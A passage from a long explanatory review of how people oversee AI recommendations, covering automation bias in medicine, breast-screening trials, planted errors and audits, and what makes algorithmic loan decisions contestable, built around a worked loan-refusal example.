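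The setting favoured the AI more than a bank branch would. The professionals had no information about an applicant that the model lacked, except gender and nationality, which the fair models left out. They therefore couldn't add facts such as a hospital stay or a payslip. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their value lay in judging a candidate's particular situation, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they put the employer first.

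### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

A single experiment gives little evidence about reviewers in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It tested whether people with AI did better than people alone (which it calls "augmentation") and whether they did better than both people alone and AI alone ("synergy"). The same three researchers later helped build an automated successor, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results for generative AI.

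Both reviews measure differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 included AI alone |
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
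| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, then, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In the 2024 review, this loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether to approve a loan (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images, showed a gain (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

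People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In terms of the formula, people overrode the AI wrongly more often than rightly on hotel reviews, but mostly rightly on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

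Results vary widely around these averages. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people checking AI answers, notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 result suggests that the loss has persisted with generative AI, but it rests on only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of their agents' work, and regard this as a sanity check. The comparison is also slightly skewed, because picking the better of two measured scores after the fact tends to overstate the winner's performance.

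Using a stronger model does not automatically make a human-AI team stronger. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compares a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the much more capable GPT-4o. The gap between them was large when they worked alone but much smaller when people worked with them. People made up for some of the weaker model's failings, but they also seem to have left much of the stronger model's ability unused.

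Doctors have shown the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* says that a later trial found a modest improvement and that training in AI may strengthen the benefit. Both models in the first comparison and the model in the 2024 trial are well behind current systems. For decision tasks, a better model probably widens the gap between the AI and its reviewers, since it leaves them fewer errors to find.

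### Doctors and wrong advice

An experiment on torn knee ligaments provides real numbers for the formula. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed 200 cases from MRI scans and medical histories, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it. The AI alone was right in about 91% of these readings, so clinicians using AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

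The clinicians rejected about two-thirds of the AI's wrong diagnoses (h ≈ 0.67) and overturned fewer than 1% of its right ones (f ≈ 0.007). With e at about 0.09, the formula gives a gain of 5.5 points over the AI. The clinicians reviewed the AI's advice well, and the very low f mattered as much as the high h. If f had been 5%, they would have lost most of their gain.

Even so, in 132 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after it gave wrong advice. These cases made up 45.5% of the mistakes that remained. Clinicians outside sports medicine were more likely to be misled than specialists, but some specialists were misled too. Researchers interviewed 20 of the participants, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

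The figure of 132 probably overstates the AI's influence somewhat, because people sometimes change their minds between readings of a difficult scan regardless of the advice. In another 0.8% of readings, clinicians went from a wrong answer to a right one despite wrong advice.

Breast radiologists have done worse with bad AI advice than with none. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which readers examined 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 on which it had raised a false alarm. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without AI and 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the radiologists also looked at those images less, with eye-tracking showing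 fewer fixations and shorter gazes. This is a clear case of omission error, in which readers take the absence of a mark on the image as reassurance.

These numbers show what happens after the AI makes a mistake, but not how often it makes one. Almost a quarter of the test images were cancers the AI had missed, whereas a real screening programme finds only about five or six cancers in every 1,000 women. A hospital needs to know both how often the AI is wrong and what happens when it is to judge whether AI does its patients more good than harm.

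### Dividing the work in breast screening

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI and compared the overall results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

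Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. An earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to ecancer. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial was mainly designed to show that screening with AI was no worse on this measure.

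The benefit was not clear at first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, gives interim results for the first 80,033 women. 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups had a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

The trial is consistent with the meta-analyses. Its comparison group was two radiologists, so it shows augmentation, which the meta-analyses also found. Nobody in the trial received a diagnosis from the AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software. It also cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of assigning a second reader to the riskiest images.

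There is strong evidence for planning how to divide work between people and AI, rather than having a person review everything the AI produces. The meta-analyses also support this, but more weakly. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI divided the labour (p = 0.031), but they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests and describe these results as exploratory.

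A lender could copy the Swedish arrangement by having one officer review each clear case and two review each case near the threshold. Our applicant, at 0.46, would get a second officer, but both officers would see the same wrong income unless the second asked for a payslip.

### Explanations, confidence levels and withheld advice

If officers keep reviewing single recommendations, the bank can try to make the advice easier to judge. The most popular method is to show the AI's reasons, but the evidence on whether this helps conflicts. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy. The 2026 meta-analysis found more augmentation where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), though this result is also exploratory.

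Experiments with deliberately bad advice have also produced conflicting results. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers a trial in which clinicians received predictions from systematically biased models. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

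In one experiment, researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI's mammogram recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but not obviously so. When radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the altered cases (65 of 180). Explanations reduced that rate, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*.

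The type of explanation may account for some of the disagreement. An explanation helps a reviewer catch an error only if it points to something the reviewer can check. A radiologist, for example, can look at the spot that the software highlighted. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw positive and negative grades for each characteristic, which gave them little to check. Every participant with AI saw these grades, so the experiment doesn't show whether they helped.

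Showing the AI's confidence has done no better on average. The 2024 meta-analysis found that it had no significant effect. In the knee experiment, each diagnosis came with a confidence level and a coloured bar, and the researchers warned the clinicians not to rely on diagnoses with low confidence. The AI still misled them most often when its confidence was only 25%. Some of this is to be expected, since the AI is most often wrong at that level. But over part of the low-confidence range, the clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it.

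A bank could go further and hide the advice when it is likely to do harm. The knee researchers estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis in 16 of the 200 cases would have cut misleading events from 132 to 77 and total mistakes from 290 to 265, while reducing helpful corrections only from 833 to 806. For the withheld cases, they substituted each clinician's unaided answer. The true gain is probably smaller, because they chose the cases using the same data on which they estimated the benefit. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports another simulation, in which withholding poor predictions helped when the person was better than the AI, but showing everything was preferable when the AI was better. Neither simulation shows how people would behave if advice were sometimes withheld. They might take its absence as a sign of trouble or its presence as a guarantee.

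### Judging first, and the effort of disagreeing

Another approach is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the advice. In the experiment with altered mammogram recommendations, some radiologists did this and could then revise their answer. They changed a correct first reading to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, only slightly below the 36.1% error rate among those who saw the advice first. The comparison is rough because the two rates measure slightly different things, but recording a first judgement seems to give little protection if reviewers are free to change it.

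A stronger version keeps the judgements separate to the end. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional screening, but it needs as many readers as before, so a hospital doesn't get the reduction in workload that the other Swedish trial achieved.

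Even when a person and a model judge cases independently, someone needs good judgement to settle their disagreements. Suppose the bank's model is 98% accurate, an officer working alone is 90% accurate, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 files they will disagree on 116, and the model will be right on 98 of those. A committee must settle more than 84% of the disagreements correctly to match the model's accuracy. If it sided with the officer and the model equally often, it would do worse than the model alone. But the officer and the model would both be wrong on only two files, so few errors would go unnoticed, and a committee that could ask for payslips to check the disputed files might do very well.

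Deliberate friction requires people to put in some effort before they accept advice, such as typing a reason or waiting for the recommendation to appear. Researchers call the stricter versions cognitive forcing. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* finds that review articles mostly recommend countermeasures without assessing whether they work, but notes that researchers have tested cognitive forcing in experiments.

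There is better evidence that making AI errors harder to correct can weaken review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. This supports the worry about loan officers who must write a memo to approve a loan but need only click to refuse it.

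Added effort helps reviewers when it goes into checking the advice. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, an experiment on AI-based selection of job candidates, found that how intensively people verified the advice influenced the quality of their decisions. An officer can tick a box to confirm "I have reviewed this file" without verifying anything, but has to look at the payslip to fill in a field for the income it shows. Added steps may also become less effective with repetition. Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command much less often after 50 permission prompts than at the start of a session.

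### Time, planted errors and audits

The evidence that more time helps people review AI advice is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites some experiments in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and others in which they depended on it less. The effect may vary with the task. In the knee experiment, the average reading time fell from 14.0 seconds to 9.4 with AI while accuracy rose, so faster reading isn't always careless. Extra time is worth providing when reviewers can use it for something, such as getting a payslip from an applicant, which can't be done in nine seconds.

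In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that directed their attention, such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops were small and measured experiences rather than accuracy, so they suggest that directing reviewers' attention may help but don't show that it catches more errors.

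Planted errors help a bank measure how often an officer catches the model's mistakes, because real mistakes may be too rare to give a precise estimate. If the model is 98% accurate, an officer sees only about 20 errors in 1,000 files. If a later check shows that the officer caught 10 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 30% and 70%. With 100 planted errors and 50 catches, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. The bank must also check how many correct recommendations the officer overturned. Otherwise, it will reward the officer who distrusts the model most, even though that officer may be doing the most damage.

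Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure reviewers, as in the mammogram experiments. A single session can't show whether planting them regularly keeps staff alert for months. Signal detection theory suggests that if planted errors raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to 7%, an officer who adapts to the higher rate will be too ready to override the system's real recommendations. Quick feedback after each planted file might help, because officers would learn what a real error looks like. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's findings, similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, but doesn't report a test of this.

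Some faults show up only across many cases. For example, none of the professionals who chose among 12 pairs of applicants could have seen that the group as a whole had begun to favour men. To catch such faults as well as individual errors, Gaube and colleagues propose several layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns over weeks and has the system redesigned or retrained, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. They drew this framework from several disciplines and have not tested whether organisations that adopt it make fewer mistakes.

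Checking a random sample is the simplest way to find such patterns. If one income record in ten were wrong, an auditor who compared 50 randomly chosen files with payslips would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. Audits are much worse at finding rare faults. If 2% of files had errors, a sample of 100 would still have a 13% chance of containing none. An audit also comes too late for the applicants in the sample unless the bank reopens their cases.

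The legal scholar Johann Laux calls the attitude behind these arrangements "institutionalised distrust". Because any official may err or abuse their position, democracies give officials limited powers and fixed terms, require them to give reasons, and let courts review what they do. Laux argues that human overseers of AI need similar treatment, because they too may lack competence or have bad incentives. He bases this on principles of institutional design, not on a trial comparing banks that follow these principles with banks that don't.

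Distrust also has drawbacks. An officer who expects every override to count against them will stop overriding, so both h and f will fall. The bank can reduce that risk by auditing cases where officers agreed with the AI as well as those where they overrode it, and by judging officers on the evidence they had when they decided. Approving our applicant at 0.46 after seeing a payslip for €2,600 would then count as good work even if the applicant later defaulted.

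## What makes a decision contestable

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision, or the system behind it, and to have it changed if the challenge is sound. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan because the bank recorded the wrong income can contest the refusal if they can show a payslip to a reviewer who can then approve the loan. If the bank reads every complaint but always replies that the decision stands, applicants can object, but the refusals aren't contestable. A contestable decision doesn't have to change whenever somebody objects, since some challenges are mistaken.

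Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, note that ethical guidelines increasingly call for contestability without saying what the process should look like. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) draws on administrative law and lists questions a designer has to settle, such as who may contest, which decisions they may contest and what information they need. It also asks whether a review by algorithm would simply produce the same decision. In the loan case it would, because the model gives 0.46 every time anyone runs it on the same file.

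### Override, explanation and recourse

A reviewer can override a decision without the decision subject ever hearing of it. Some writers call a system contestable when they mean that staff can override it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes AI agents that propose labels for data from heating and cooling equipment. A human steward can reject or modify the agents' arguments before the system saves a label. This may well prevent mistakes, but nobody outside the company gets a say. Likewise, a loan officer's power to override helps our applicant only if the officer happens to doubt something in the file.

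Explanation provides information. Schmude and colleagues (2025) describe its purpose as understanding, whereas contestability lets people challenge and appeal.

Recourse means steps a decision subject can take to get a better decision next time, assuming this one was correct. Someone who really earns €2,100 might work extra hours, reach €2,400 and apply again. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, successful recourse changes the facts as well as the decision, because the higher income makes repayment more likely. Someone who contests a decision instead believes that the facts already support a different one, as our applicant's true income does.

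Some researchers treat recourse as a form of contestability, according to Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*. Keeping the two separate is more useful here, because a bank that offers only recourse never has to consider whether it made a mistake.

### Changing one decision or the whole system

In the narrow sense, contestability means being able to get one decision reversed. Kars Alfrink and colleagues use the word much more broadly. Their definition, quoted in *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026), covers AI systems that are "open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle", including during design. Alfrink and colleagues drew five system features and six development practices from earlier research. The features include built-in limits on what a system may do alone and a way to request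 human review. The practices include open disagreement about design choices and third-party oversight.

Under the narrow sense of contestability, our applicant could get the bank to correct the income it had recorded for them. If the error came from a payroll feed that under-recorded thousands of incomes, only the people who noticed and complained would get theirs corrected. Under the broad sense, somebody could also make the bank repair the feed, and customers could have objected earlier, when the bank was deciding whether to count missed payments that followed an illness.

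The broad sense is harder to define. A bank could hold consultations and invite outside audits for years without giving any refused applicant a remedy. Both senses still require some of the same preparation. Unless the bank records the model version, inputs and threshold used for each decision, nobody can later work out what happened to one applicant or to many.

In 2020, people in the UK overturned a grading algorithm although they had no way to contest its individual decisions. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had used it to set final-year grades because the pandemic had restricted exams. Critics objected that students could not appeal their grades. After protests, teacher-assessed grades replaced the algorithm's, according to Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021). The students knew that the algorithm had graded all of them and could easily find each other, advantages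 that people refused a loan lack because they rarely know who else was refused.

The same University of Melbourne article raises two questions. On what grounds can anyone contest a decision if the algorithm did exactly what its programmers intended? And should people be able to challenge the use of an algorithm in the first place?

### What 21 landlords wanted

Most proposals for contestable AI come from theory. Yurrita and colleagues instead interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read a fictional letter from their own city accusing them of an illegal holiday rental, with a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and six weeks to object by phone. They then read a sheet about the AI system involved, which the researchers based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed.

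Every participant first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The sheet explained their risk score by listing the features that had raised it, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report against them was anonymous, but they wanted a justification. One participant said, "Don't give me these numbers," and wanted to hear what they had done wrong. Many also asked for the policy behind the accusation, to check whether they had broken it.

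Whether participants wanted to know more depended on what they could do with the information. Someone with a rental licence would only have to send it in. Some participants began to question the system itself when they imagined never having rented out the property, because that is hard to prove. Those who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how it worked, while those with experience in AI fairness wanted to examine the feature weights and the developers' choices. Our applicant has an easier case, since one payslip is strong evidence and nobody needs to understand the model to read it.

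Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, partly because a person could deal with grey areas. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought challenging the system itself would be more feasible if the people affected acted together. They also agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

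One participant suggested that the city contact people to discuss the reasons before sending a warning. This would work very well for a lender too. A message such as "We have your monthly income as €2,100. Is that right?" would have caught our applicant's error before the bank refused the loan, and would have cost much less than an appeal.

The interviews probably overstate how keen people are to contest decisions. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the accusation was imaginary. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, yet some participants noticed problems with the system only when they read it. Yurrita and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other public enforcement but warn against assuming the same elsewhere, so a bank would need to ask its own customers.

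Meeting these needs also takes staff. A city may hope to handle appeals with the time it saves on first decisions, but Yurrita and colleagues point out that that time may not be enough. A faulty system that accuses thousands of people could easily create more work than it saves.

### The course of a challenge

Diakopoulos divides an idealised challenge into six steps. In the loan case they would go like this:

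1. **Harm discovery:** the applicant learns of the refusal.
2. **System explanation:** the applicant asks why and hears that the main factor was a recorded income of €2,100.
3. **Challenge consideration:** the applicant compares this with a payslip and decides whether to object.
4. **Challenge argument:** the applicant sends the payslip and argues for approval.
5. **AI system argument:** the bank may defend the refusal, for instance by saying that its lending policy protects people from debts they can't afford.
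6. **Resolution:** somebody decides whether the refusal stands.

Diakopoulos treats the AI system as the opponent in this argument, although at a bank, staff would usually defend the decision. He thinks an AI system should not judge the dispute, no matter who defends the decision. Citing Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, he adds that an operator who rules on challenges needs access to the reasons behind the system's outputs and the authority to act on them.

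In Diakopoulos's example, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high relative to their income. The applicant could dispute the facts by replying that the bank has the wrong figures. Or they could accept the figures and dispute the norms, arguing that a norm of fair lending should override a policy that looks only at this ratio.

Real disputes are messier than the ideal version, which assumes that the applicant has the power to demand an answer. Diakopoulos cites a study of dozens of actual cases in which the process was often prolonged, and notes that operators may avoid answering by denying responsibility, withholding information or delaying. Groups such as unions can keep up the pressure for longer than one person can, as the landlords also expected.

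The six steps describe how a challenge proceeds. The decision maker in the sixth step also needs a standard for judging whether the challenge should succeed, which the steps do not provide.

### Wrong by the bank's own standard

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a loan decision by the bank's own standard. They assume that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay and has chosen how much risk of error to accept. They then define three decisions about the same applicant.

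The **normatively correct** decision is the one the bank would make if it could see the future. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The decision is then

d* = y.

The **epistemically correct** decision is the best one given the applicant's true facts, x. If p(x) is the real probability that someone with those facts repays, and τ is the threshold, then

d(x) = 1 (approve) if p(x) > τ, and 0 (refuse) otherwise.

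The **actual** decision depends on what the bank has, which is a model p̂ and a file x̃:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Even if the bank applies its threshold perfectly, its decision can be wrong if the model doesn't match reality or the file doesn't match the applicant. A decision is epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x) and normatively contestable if it differs from d*. The term "normative" is a little misleading here, because Diakopoulos uses it for arguments about law, policy or ethics, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues call a loan normatively correct if the borrower repays it.

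The two kinds of contestability can come apart. Suppose the model's estimates are right whenever the file is right:

| Refused applicant | Epistemically contestable? | Normatively contestable? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct file, 0.46, would have defaulted | No | No |
| Correct file, 0.46, would have repaid | No | Yes |
| Wrong income, should be 0.55, would have repaid | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong income, should be 0.55, would have defaulted | Yes | No |

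Out of 100 applicants with correct files and a repayment probability of 0.46, about 46 would repay, but the bank refuses all 100. By this definition, the refusals of those who would repay are normatively contestable, but nobody can tell at the time which ones they are. Our applicant is in one of the last two rows and doesn't need to know which, because the refusal broke the bank's own rule in both.

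A lender may be able to defend some wrong predictions as unavoidable. *Transparency as design publicity* makes this argument about algorithmic decisions in general, on the grounds that the information needed for perfect prediction doesn't exist and that collecting more data may cost too much or intrude on people's privacy. This defence doesn't cover a wrong income figure that a payslip would have corrected.

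### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove the refusal wrong

An explanation of a refusal can look absurd, such as when it implies that asking for more money would have helped. Using a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, Freiesleben and colleagues built a model that rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. They chose this case from all the rejected applicants because it needed the smallest change. The model was a decision tree with no limit on its depth, so it overfitted, learning quirks of its training data. It was right 68% of the time, but 70% of the borrowers were good risks, so approving everybody would have been right slightly more often.

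Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if two nearly identical files deserve the same decision, a model that approves one and refuses the other has made at least one mistake. This doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because the mistake could be the approval.

Their counterexample uses a single feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1. People with the value x repay with probability x, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for values below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while an applicant at 0.26 would get 0.52 and be approved. Both true probabilities are below 0.5, so neither applicant should get a loan. The refusal was therefore correct, even though the two decisions conflict, as the applicant suspected.

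LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one file, supports even less. If a well-fitting LIME formula contradicts a sound intuition, such as that a higher income shouldn't hurt an applicant, some of the model's probabilities nearby must be wrong, but the decisions may all be right. In the invented model, estimates fall as x rises above 0.5, although the true probability rises. An applicant at 0.60 gets an estimate of 0.80. The slope has the wrong sign, but everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 is correctly approved.

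An anchor is a rule that is enough to fix the model's output, so the conflict here is between two rules. The model might refuse nearly everyone with a certain combination of traits, while under a sound rule of thumb another combination is always enough for approval. If enough nearby files meet both conditions, the model has misjudged some of them. In the counterexample for anchors, the person's own file doesn't meet the rule of thumb's condition, which matters more than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. If our applicant met a condition that was always enough for approval, the refusal would be wrong, and nobody would need an anchor to show it. Such conditions are rare in lending, however, since large debts can outweigh even a very high salary.

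Most models make some errors, so finding one in a similar case is weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong. It can still help people decide what to check, as a counterfactual about income would for our applicant, but only the payslip shows that the refusal was wrong.

### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that are equally accurate on test data disagree about an individual person. This can happen because developers make some arbitrary choices when they build a model, such as the random number that starts the training.

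Suppose our applicant's file is correct, including the income of €2,100. The bank repeats its development process 100 times, varying only the choices it had no strong reason to make one way or the other. Of the resulting models, 62 reject the application and 38 approve it.

There is a correct decision for this file, though nobody knows what it is. If it's approval, the 62 models that refuse are wrong. If it's refusal, the 38 that approve are wrong. Either way, at least 38% of the models are wrong about this applicant. In general,

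chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse),

so the estimated lower bound is 0.38. The theorem behind this assumes that:

- the facts on file are correct
- the bank's model is a random draw from the same process as the others, so that the bank has no good reason to think its own model is better

The estimate also depends on drawing the comparison models at random, without regard to this applicant. With only 100 of them, the true bound could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.48. Very small sets tend to make the estimate too low; for example, if there are only two models and they agree, the estimate is zero.

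The 0.38 is a bound on how often models built this way decide this applicant's case wrongly. An applicant could easily misread it as the chance that this refusal is wrong. The refusal is wrong only if approval was the correct decision, and we can't tell how likely that is by counting models. A low figure can also mislead. If all 100 models refused, the bound would be zero, but they could all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

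Disagreement also has two different causes. If the estimates cluster between 0.44 and 0.53, the applicant is borderline. By the bank's own reckoning, approving and refusing then have almost the same expected cost, so it can't claim to lose much by approving. If the estimates range from 0.10 to 0.90, the bank knows very little about this applicant, and its estimate of 0.46 looks far more precise than it is.

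Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to tell applicants how much its models disagree, but they don't say how much disagreement should reverse a decision. A majority vote among the 100 models would still refuse our applicant. The split therefore better supports a careful second look than automatic approval. Measuring it would also take a lot of work, because the bank would have to train many models and make sure each met its standards.

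### A wrong figure in the file

In the true case, the applicant earns €2,600, but the models split 62–38 on a file that lists €2,100. The split no longer bounds the chance of error, because the theorem requires a correct file.

The argument from incorrect data is simpler and stronger. Suppose the bank's model gives the right decision whenever it receives the right facts. The applicant proves that their income is €2,600, and the model approves the application with that figure. The refusal therefore differs from the epistemically correct decision, and the bank should reverse it by its own standard.

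The assumption is a strong one, because no real model is always right. But the bank can't easily deny it, because saying that the model might be wrong about someone earning €2,600 would cast doubt on the model it used to refuse the loan. The applicant would also find it awkward to argue both that the bank's model is one arbitrary choice among 100 and that its estimate of 0.55 settles the matter. The applicant could make the two arguments as alternatives, but the one about the income error is better and doesn't need the other.

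To find such errors, people have to know what is in their file, but applicants usually know only what they entered themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues mention court records that belong to someone with the same name and duplicate entries in a credit history. They recommend showing people the data used about them and letting them test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model, which they call "what-if" access. Our applicant could enter €2,600 and see the estimate rise to 0.55 before appealing.

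A bank may worry that what-if access would reveal how its model works or teach people which lies to tell. Limiting the number of queries would help with the first problem. Checking payslips would help with the second, because an applicant who learns that an income of €2,600 would be enough would still have to prove it.

### Evidence the model never considered

In the variation where the income really is €2,100, the old missed payment followed a long hospital stay. No figure is wrong, and the refusal may be epistemically correct given the facts the model uses. The hospital stay is what Freiesleben and colleagues call "overruling evidence" if considering it would change the correct decision.

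They rely on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, under which beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. Their theorem is that the best possible predictor makes no more errors on average when it has extra information, because it could always ignore that information and do exactly as well as before.

Suppose 100 applicants have files like this one, and 46 of them would repay. Fifty of the 100 missed the payment because of a hospital stay, and 28 of those would repay, compared with 18 of the other 50. If the bank refuses everyone, it wrongly refuses 46 people. If it approves only the hospital group, it makes 40 errors: 22 bad loans and 18 wrong refusals.

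If all errors count equally, this works only at a threshold of 0.50. Suppose a stricter bank has a threshold of 0.90 and approves 100 people who each have a 92% chance of repaying. It then learns that half of them have a 99% chance and the other half 85%, so it refuses the second half. Its expected errors rise from 8 to 43, nearly all of them wrongful refusals. The bank has still done better by its own standard, because a threshold of 0.90 means it counts a default as nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. More evidence helps the bank meet its own goal, which may not be the applicant's.

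In practice, no bank has the best possible predictor. Our bank has never recorded hospital stays, so it doesn't know that the figure is 56%. The applicant has to persuade someone that the missed payment is weaker evidence about future repayment than it would otherwise be, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. The reviewer will also hear a selective account, since an applicant who had both a hospital stay and a gambling problem would probably mention only the hospital stay. This gives the reviewer reason to ask questions but hardly justifies refusing to listen. With an estimate of 0.46, a modest change is enough to reverse the decision, so the bank has more reason to listen than it would at 0.10.

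Contesting decisions cannot correct every mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a bank refusing a loan to an applicant who will later win the lottery and be able to repay, although all the evidence points against the applicant. The refusal is normatively incorrect, but the applicant has no way to prove this to the bank.

### Disputing the bank's standard

This account gives applicants leverage without requiring anyone to agree about ethics. Few disputes reach a court, and a bank finds it harder to dismiss an argument based on its own rules than one based on someone else's values. But the bank also has to want to follow those rules. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the two sides share a goal, and that many real disputes are adversarial. A bank that would earn €500 from a loan may not want to spend €600 of staff time checking whether it should have approved the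 loan.

The account has much less to offer someone who thinks that the standard is wrong. It takes the threshold as given, so an applicant with a correct file and a score of 0.46 can't use it to argue that 0.50 is too strict. It also doesn't help someone who objects to a model that uses postcodes, if postcodes do predict repayment. The data may reflect past discrimination, and a decision can be epistemically correct because it accurately predicts the results of that discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues say that they leave such ethical objections aside. The account offers nothing to someone who believes that no machine should judge loan applications, since that complaint isn't about the estimate, the file or the outcome.

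An applicant might get a little further by holding the bank to its other commitments as well as its threshold. For example, if the bank's published policy treats a false refusal as 1.2 times as bad as a false approval, the threshold should be about 0.455, and an applicant at 0.46 should pass. This argument still relies on the bank's own principles, but it challenges the threshold itself. It fails if the bank has never said how it weighs the two errors, or has said it weighs them equally.

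In the framework of Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, people contest a decision by citing a norm, and the decision maker must also cite a norm to justify it. The norm can come from law, company policy or ethics, but it must come from outside the algorithm. Otherwise a bank could defend refusing a loan by saying that its model recommended it. Their interactive tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a decision.

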